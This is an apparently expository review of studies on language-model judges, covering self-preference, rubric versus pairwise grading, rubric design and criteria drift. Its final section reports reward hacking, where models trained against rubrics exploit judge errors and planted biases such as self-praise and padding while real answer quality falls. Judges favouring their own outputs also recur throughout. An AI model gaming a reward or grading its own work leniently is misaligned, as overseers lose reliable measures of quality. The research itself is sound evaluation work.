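A judge might recognise its own answers by their style. To remove that cue, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had the judges grade choices instead of prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Each element was an existing sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria, without knowing which model had made each one.

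Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The team therefore used a regression to adjust for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, which left a self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when the team excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection one of two adjacent scores.

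Excluding judges after seeing their scores is a little risky because the result depends on the exclusion. But a second analysis, which kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect vary between them, also found no significant self-preference on average. It did find large differences between judges, so some may have favoured their own selections while others disfavoured them, which an average near zero would not show.

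The team then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. Each selection appeared once with the label "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

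All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the other label. Six scored selections higher than they had blind when the label was "own", and lower when it was the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the other label.

The label effect is a failure to apply the criteria. The rubric described each end of every scale, and none of the descriptions mentioned authorship. A label could in principle be legitimate evidence. If a reader can't check a medical claim, knowing that a doctor wrote it is a reason to trust it. But these labels gave no information about the other model's ability, and the judges could read everything they were grading.

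The effect also varied with the criterion. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A general preference for its own work would not explain the lower feasibility scores. The judge may have learned to associate its own work with ideas that are original but hard to carry out. Developers can prevent the effect by leaving out the labels, which are most likely to appear when a model reviews and revises its own drafts.

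#### Judges from the same model family

Awuni and colleagues studied a related preference, for answers by other models from the judge's family. Judges from the four families compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers. An answer's support is 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one, and 0 if it loses in both.

| Family | Own-family judge's support for this family | Same judge's average support for the other families | Other judges' average support for this family |
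|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

How much more a judge supports its own family than other families is mostly a measure of how good that family's answers are. Across the four families, the two had a correlation of 0.95. By this measure, the Qwen judge has a strong bias of 16 points and the Yi judge has none, but every judge rated Qwen's answers favorably and most rated Yi's unfavorably.

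The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other judges gave them 0.544, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and about 3 for Llama. The Yi judge had therefore favoured its own family too, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden this.

The preference didn't shrink when the team controlled for answer length or for the verdicts of human raters. The human check is fairly weak, because two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The true effect may be larger than measured. More than half of the verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, and a reversed pair counts as a tie, which hides any preference the judge had.

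Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Those answers were more predictable to the judges, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with 4 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictable wording caused the preference, since whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge might also raise the judge's preference for it in other ways.

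If predictability is the cause, judges have something like an unstated criterion that an answer should read the way they would have written it. This has some basis, since people also prefer clear and natural prose. But predictability depends partly on the judge. A Yi answer is more predictable to a Yi judge than to a Llama judge, though its quality is the same. A criterion that favors each judge's own model family would be hard to defend.

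Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity matters much, because each of their models had a recognisable pattern of choices but didn't favour that pattern on average. But their experiment used the same wording for every model, so it removed familiarity of wording, which is what Awuni and colleagues measured. The two results are compatible if judges respond to familiar wording but not to familiar ideas.

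#### Self-preference with explicit criteria

On open-ended tasks, some apparent self-preference could come from applying a consistent standard. A model whose learned judgment favors cautious medical advice will write cautious answers and grade cautious answers above bolder ones, no matter who wrote them. This explanation doesn't apply to criteria that a program can check.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two sets of such criteria. IFEval consists of prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the team turned each of its unit tests into a criterion. Twelve judges had to say whether each answer met each criterion, without running a program. The team then looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

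self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The team also calculated the ratio on HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, so they treated the majority verdict of five judges from different families as correct.

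| Judge | Instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical advice (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 failed so few instructions that its true ratio could be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53. On code, most judges clearly favoured themselves.

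GPT-5's ratio of 20 could come from misunderstanding the problems rather than from extreme favouritism. GPT-5 was an excellent judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own programs probably failed mostly on difficult points that it had misunderstood, and a model that misreads a problem while writing a program is likely to misread it again while grading. Weaker models' programs fail for more obvious reasons. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and for the quality of the judge, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But those controls wouldn't remove the effect of a model repeating its own misunderstanding, which would be an error in applying the criterion and wouldn't require the judge to recognise or favour its own work.

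On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did, which could be enough to change the order of leading models. The effect was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe faults, such as failing to direct a user to emergency help. Deciding whether a patient needs urgent care often takes more judgment than checking a fact, so a judge's preference for the answer it would have given can affect the score more. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, so not all judges favor their own.

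Explicit criteria reduce self-preference but don't remove it. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria, though asking a judge for a single score worked about as well as giving it a list of criteria. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one dimension at a time. Dividing the task further doesn't always help. Judging each criterion in a separate call, which keeps the criteria from interfering with each other, produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all together.

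A majority vote of judges from five families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on IFEval, and it was at least as accurate as its individual members. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two competing models, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families equally represented.

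## Whether graders do better with written criteria or without them

A judge can follow a rubric faithfully and still grade badly if the rubric leaves out what matters. Sadler and Pollitt expected this to happen often with complex work, because they doubted that anyone could choose the right criteria before reading it. To test this, researchers need people or models to grade the same kind of work with and without a rubric, and a way to tell which verdicts were better.

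### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 51 lawyers, whose median experience was 10 years. The 30 tasks came from a benchmark built by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

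Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels. The prompts were identical except for a profile that set six dimensions (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment, and nuance) to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

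| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality answer | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The win rate counts individual judgments, and a tied rubric score counts as half a win. The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task. It is 1 if the pooled order of the three levels is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average 0.

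Pooling judgments makes a modest advantage look much larger. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a typical task. If each of them independently picks the better answer with probability 0.669, a majority of the 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 therefore reflects the accuracy of a panel, not of a single lawyer, who was right only about two times in three. Pooling did little for the rubric scores. Even after averaging, they put the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on only 17 of the 30 tasks.

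The team also tested eight judge models, and all of them had higher win rates with comparison. The table shows five.

| Judge | Win rate with rubric | Win rate with comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.427 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.449 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.533 | 0.820 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.446 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.465 | 0.890 |

Four of these five judges did slightly worse with the rubric than they would have done by guessing.

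### How much of the advantage was length

The higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a grader that always picked the longer answer would have beaten every judge in the table.

To measure the effect of length, 12 of the lawyers made 300 more judgments on pairs they had seen before, except that Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewritten version had about 2,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

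Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that depends on length, L, and a remainder, Q:

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length, though the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%. This share doesn't measure bias, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful analysis along with the extra words. With lengths balanced, the equations imply a win rate of 57%, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. But the lawyers didn't score the rewritten answers with the rubrics, so we don't know whether the rubrics' win rate would have fallen too.

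Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice picked the higher-quality answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years, and they gained the least from comparing answers instead of using the rubric. This doesn't fit well with the idea that comparison lets experts use knowledge they can't put into words. If it did, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most. But the senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been less impressed by length or have disagreed with the prompt about what makes legal work excellent.

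### Why the rubrics barely separated the levels

The lawyers gave the excellent answer more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons on a single criterion, the same in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%.

The rubrics may have measured the wrong things. In a sample of five rubrics with 84 items, 67 items corresponded to one of the six dimensions in the prompt, but most of those were about completeness. If a criterion requires a memo to mention a filing deadline, a memo that merely states the deadline meets it as well as one that works out what happens if the client misses it. In Messick's terms, a rubric made up of such criteria underrepresents the construct. Or the ties may be correct, because both memos contained what a client needed and differed only in polish.

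GPT-5.4's rubric scores suggest a less obvious explanation, that the "excellent" answers contained more faults. Its average points for merits rose with quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 would have put the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Longer answers have more room for invented facts and irrelevant material, and if GPT-5.4 counted these faults correctly, the deductions were justified. This doesn't explain the lawyers' own rubric scores, which changed little without the deductions.

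### No measure of quality independent of method

All of these results treat the labels in Claude's prompt as the truth about which answer is better. Yang and colleagues explain that they had no firmer standard because the two grading methods define quality differently. A rubric defines it as meeting certain criteria, while comparison defines it as what experts prefer, so using either definition as the standard makes the other method wrong whenever the two disagree.

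Researchers have tried three ways around this. Some measure how well graders agree, but graders may agree because they all respond to something superficial. Some use an outside result, such as which side won a case, but a good brief can lose because the facts favored the other side. Others create answers of known quality, as this study did.

The third approach still requires someone to confirm that the answers differ in quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 also picked the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, but this check used pairwise comparison, one of the two methods being tested. The study is therefore stronger evidence that pairwise comparison detects the differences created by the prompt than that a client would pay for them.

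In the study, the lawyers graded single answers with a rubric and pairs without one, so the gap could come from either the lack of criteria or the presence of a second answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports that on US law exams, a judge comparing pairs with a rubric did about as well as one grading single answers with the same kind of rubric. This is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the written criteria.

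### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

JudgeBench's pairs have an answer key, so researchers can count how often a judge picks the correct answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested judges at Meta on 350 of these pairs, with rubrics the judges had written themselves. They also used PPE, about 10,000 pairs on which people had voted. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer on JudgeBench and the answer people preferred on PPE.

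| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human votes | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Refined recursively | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% |

Criteria written from the question alone made GPT-4o less accurate than guessing. Ties may explain some of this, because two answers can easily both meet a set of general criteria, which leaves no winner. Reading sample answers before writing the criteria helped GPT-4o on JudgeBench but not on the human votes. Recursive refinement helped in every case, by up to 17.7 points over no rubric.

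The refinement has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. In the haemophilia case, "gives sound emergency advice" might become "tells the clinician to call for help at once" and "gives a dose of clotting factor".
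3. The system discards any new criterion that overlaps with an existing one, or that favours answers from a weak model over answers from a strong one.
4. It repeats the splitting and filtering until it has rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench this raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. Whether extra criteria help depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose there are m criteria with equal weights. Each favours the better answer with average strength μ and has errors of size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The upper limit that Shen and colleagues derive for the chance of a wrong verdict falls as this quantity rises:

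m × μ² / (σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ))

If the criteria's errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 7 criteria to 20 nearly triples the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the combined score. If ρ is 0.5, the ratio rises only from 1.75 to 1.90 times μ²/σ², its value for a single criterion. Adding overlapping criteria, such as more questions about whether an answer is clear, therefore helps little. For this reason, the system gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with one another, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

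Some of the gain may come from the sample answers rather than from better criteria. Accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all the samples and 72.4% when Gemini did. JudgeBench's questions have right answers, and Gemini may have supplied some that GPT-4o couldn't find, which then became criteria. If so, the rubric would help in the same way as the worked solutions that helped GPT-4 grade mathematics in MT-Bench. This is less likely to explain the gain of 6.6 points on human votes, where there is often no single right answer.

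The result supports written criteria, but it also supports Sadler's doubts about preset ones. Each successful rubric applied to a single question, and the model wrote it after reading answers to that question. The rubrics were preset only in that the model finished them before the judge saw the two answers it would grade.

### Adding structure to a good rubric

A developer who already has an expert rubric might hope to improve it in a similar way. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods of grading with one:

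- **Single rubric.** The judge receives the experts' rubric in one prompt.
- **List of items.** The judge checks each item on the experts' list in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition.** A model divides the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Metaprompting.** A model rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A program called DSPy revises the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

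The team tested five models on school essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error, the gap between its score and the experts' as a share of the scale. The "divided" column gives results from the list of items for the two biology tasks and from criteria decomposition for the other two.

| Task | Single rubric | Divided | Metaprompting | DSPy |
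|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The plain rubric was the best or nearly the best on every task, but some weaker models benefited from a list. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when the model checked one item at a time.

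The comparison is biased towards the plain rubric, though, because the experts used the same rubric to produce the reference scores. A decomposed rubric could be a better standard and still produce larger errors because it differs from the one the experts followed. The decomposition and DSPy methods also had to learn from synthetic answers, which may not have resembled the real ones. Since all five methods use a rubric, the study can't show how the judges would have done without one.

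#### Accuracy on a single criterion

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests only how well judges apply criteria. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a response and one criterion, and the judge must decide whether the response meets the criterion. On the 1,452 hard items, balanced accuracy was 56.0% for GPT-4o, 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72.3% for GPT-5.1 and 84.8% for OpenAI's o3. Guessing would give 50%.

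The hard items are those on which four judge models had repeatedly disagreed, so ordinary criteria are easier to judge. The score for o3 is inflated because o3 and another model set the labels for these items. Human reviewers checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark and agreed with 85% of them.

Pan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they checked one criterion per call than when they went through the whole list at once. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% on single criteria and 70.4% on full lists, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. The RAND results seem to conflict with this, possibly because the two studies changed different things. Pan and colleagues kept the criteria and changed only how many the judge considered at a time. RAND's criteria decomposition also replaced the criteria and the way of combining them, so a judge could have applied the new criteria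 perfectly and still given the wrong score.

Judges tended to do badly on criteria without a clear boundary, such as whether a response stays on topic or keeps to an assigned role, which is consistent with the third view. But GPT-4o scored lowest, at 61.3%, on whether items appear in the required order. Checking order takes almost no interpretation, so judges sometimes fail to apply a rubric simply because they don't check the response properly.

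### Criteria drift

People who write criteria often change them once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who had built products with language models. The practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a model that extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that match those marks.

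One participant, P8, had a criterion that the extracted names should be proper nouns. At first P8 marked an output as bad if even one name wasn't. After seeing more outputs, P8 wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. P8 also said twice that they had marked an output as bad to be consistent with their earlier marks, although they didn't think it was bad. EvalGen was using those marks to choose its checks, so it was fitting the checks to a standard that P8 no longer held. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, P8 answered 2 out of 7.

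Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. The paper calls this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said participant P7, who was unsure whether names taken from hashtags should count.

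Two other participants had the same rule about hashtags but meant different things by it. P5 didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while P9 wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the symbol, which suited P9 but not P5. P5 worked out what the rule should say only after grading several outputs.

The study was small and had no comparison group grading with fixed criteria. It also doesn't show that drift makes criteria better. P8 may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's output and lowered the standard to fit. One way to tell would be to give both versions of the rule to new graders and ask the people who need the names which set of verdicts they would accept.

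Criteria drift is a serious problem for anyone who writes a specification before seeing outputs, but less so for someone who grades a sample first. Both participants who graded first found it useful, and P2, who didn't, thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

### Revising criteria while grading

Newer tools are designed for criteria that change. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, called Attune. A model compares about a quarter of the possible pairs of texts and gives its reasons, which Attune turns into a list of criteria. Attune then assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Some contradictions are unavoidable, because a model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The user can move a text to a different score, edit a rule or delete a criterion, and Attune rescores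 the other texts to fit.

Eight experts in fields including medicine, law and education tried Attune. Most added or deleted a few criteria at the start, then rarely returned to the list and spent their time adjusting scores and rules. They may have settled on criteria quickly because the list came from real examples. They may also have accepted a plausible list too readily, and a session of about 40 minutes left little time to reconsider it.

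In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a model grades the user's rubric with a rubric for rubrics and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, those who used it wrote better rubrics than those with simpler tools. A judge model did the scoring, and the team checked its scores against two human experts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) automates the whole process. A model writes criteria from the differences between two answers, following a set of general principles, and then compares the answers on each criterion.

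### When written criteria help

Attune's technical evaluation separates the effect of a rubric from the effect of comparison, which the study of lawyers could not do. Chopra and colleagues measured how often GPT-4.1's scores exactly matched expert scores on three tasks: rating how badly simulated patients were injured, grading student essays, and rating how well products matched a search.

| Method | Injuries (1–4) | Essays (1–6) | Products (0–2) |
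|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Prompt with rubric | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Comparison | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Comparison with rubric | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Comparison and written criteria worked best together. The exact gains are uncertain because software also tuned the prompts and the team entered the rubric's rules into Attune by hand. But the rubric clearly mattered far more for injuries than for products. Established emergency-medicine guidelines for sorting patients already supplied the criteria. GPT-4.1 gave the highest severity score to one simulated patient, a child who had a pulse and made eye contact but was bleeding from the ears. Clinicians gave the child a 2. A model without the guidelines has to infer which of these signs determines the category.

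On the essays, the judge did even better when it received the number of essays that should get each score instead of a rubric. Accuracy was then 0.46 with a prompt and 0.61 with comparison. Many of the errors must therefore have come from where the judge placed its scores on the scale. Similarly, when models reviewed research papers in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparison came closer to human scores than direct rating did, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration, so the two methods had ordered the papers about equally well.

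Pairwise comparison is quick and cheap, and it is enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two models writes better memos. An examiner needs a calibrated scale, because a student can come top of a weak class and still not deserve to pass. The examiner may also have to explain the result. A rubric records which criteria an answer failed, so the student can dispute a particular mark, which a list of wins and losses against other students' answers doesn't allow. *SoK* concludes that pairwise comparison, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams.

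## What happens when models are trained against a rubric

Most of the graded answers discussed so far came from models that had not been trained on the rubric used to grade them. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model on a rubric's scores, making higher-scoring answers more likely.

Training tests a rubric much more severely than ordinary grading does. Suppose that 1 answer in 50 contains a flaw that earns undeserved points. On a benchmark, this affects 2% of scores and hardly matters. In training, a model may write 16 answers to each prompt, and the chance that at least one contains the flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. If that answer gets the highest score, training makes the flaw more common in later answers. After PReMISE's repairs, more than a third of deliberate attacks still succeeded, and training can lead a model to exploit such weaknesses even when no one is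 attacking the rubric.

### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge model marks each criterion in the prompt's rubric as met or not met.
3. The weighted share of criteria that the answer meets becomes its reward, R.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

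A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer only with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the fourth answer more likely and the first less likely, whether the fourth answer gave better advice or merely contained phrases that the judge accepts too easily.

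Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. The training judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

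Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

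By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two thirds of what the model appeared to have newly learned was therefore wrong in the panel's view. Some of the rise may be arithmetic, because once a model stops improving, genuine new credits become rare and the judge's random errors make up more of the total. But the model's HealthBench score also fell to 0.277, after rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

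The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36%, the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it. In the haemophilia example, this would mean marking "Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose" as met when the reply gives no dose. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

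It is less clear that the remaining 15% to 28% are errors. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. It scored 80.2 on a 100-point measure of agreement, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's rejected credits may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

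### Planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants one known bias at a time. One judge scores the answer by the rubric, and a second only checks for a planted feature:

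reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a warm tone, a fixed format, and self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. The table shows when exploitation began and how the trained models scored on a benchmark for each field.

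| Planted preference | Instructions: onset | Instructions: final score | Medical: onset | Medical: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Warm tone | Not exploited | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 | Not exploited | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8. Exploiting the bias reduced some models' gains from training and left others worse than before. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage.

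Wang and colleagues found that the model learned a feature sooner if the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. If helpful medical replies often end warmly, for example, training reinforces the warmth along with the helpfulness. This suggests that biases with some basis in quality, such as a preference for length, could be among the first a model exploits.

A bonus of half the rubric's scale is much larger than most biases researchers have measured in ordinary grading. But on the medical data, reducing it to 0.3 only delayed the exploitation of particular words from step 91 to step 133. Verbosity bias or self-preference that is tolerable in a benchmark may therefore be less tolerable in a reward.

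CHERRL tests ways to detect reward hacking but does not offer a fix. An AI agent that saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus, identified when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. A developer with such a tool could stop training and look for the cause.

### Faults that cost no points

Better judges can't help with a fault that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the version trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

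| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but did slightly worse on those for correctness or avoiding faults. Advice to consult a professional, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns correctness or faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but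 the team did not test it by training a model on rebalanced rubrics.

The two causes correspond to different parts of a grading standard. GPT-4o-mini shows a failure of learned judgment when it gives credit for a missing dose, because the criterion is clear and the judge misapplies it. If a judge correctly awards points for twenty facts but has no criterion for the false statements mixed in with them, the failure is in the selection of criteria. Specifications typically fail this way, as with the sorting test that a useless function could pass. A more accurate judge would not fix the problem, since it would still be applying an incomplete list.

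The separation is imperfect because the way a rubric is written can make errors of judgment more likely. If a criterion combines two requirements, a judge may give credit when only one is met. Splitting the criterion in two might prevent that error without a better judge.

The reversal also suggests that the written criteria affect how judges grade. The same three models compared the same two sets of answers, and their preferences depended on whether they had the rubric. If they graded by a learned standard and used the rubric only as a prompt, they should have preferred the original model both times.

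#### Judges without a rubric

The preference for the original model does not prove that its answers were better. The "rubric-free" judges used written criteria as well as learned judgment. Their prompt named five qualities, described points on a scale for each, and included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. In effect, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a detailed checklist for each question with one general rubric for all of them.

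Judges without a checklist can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judge models compared answers from an untrained model and a rubric-trained one for usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
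|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

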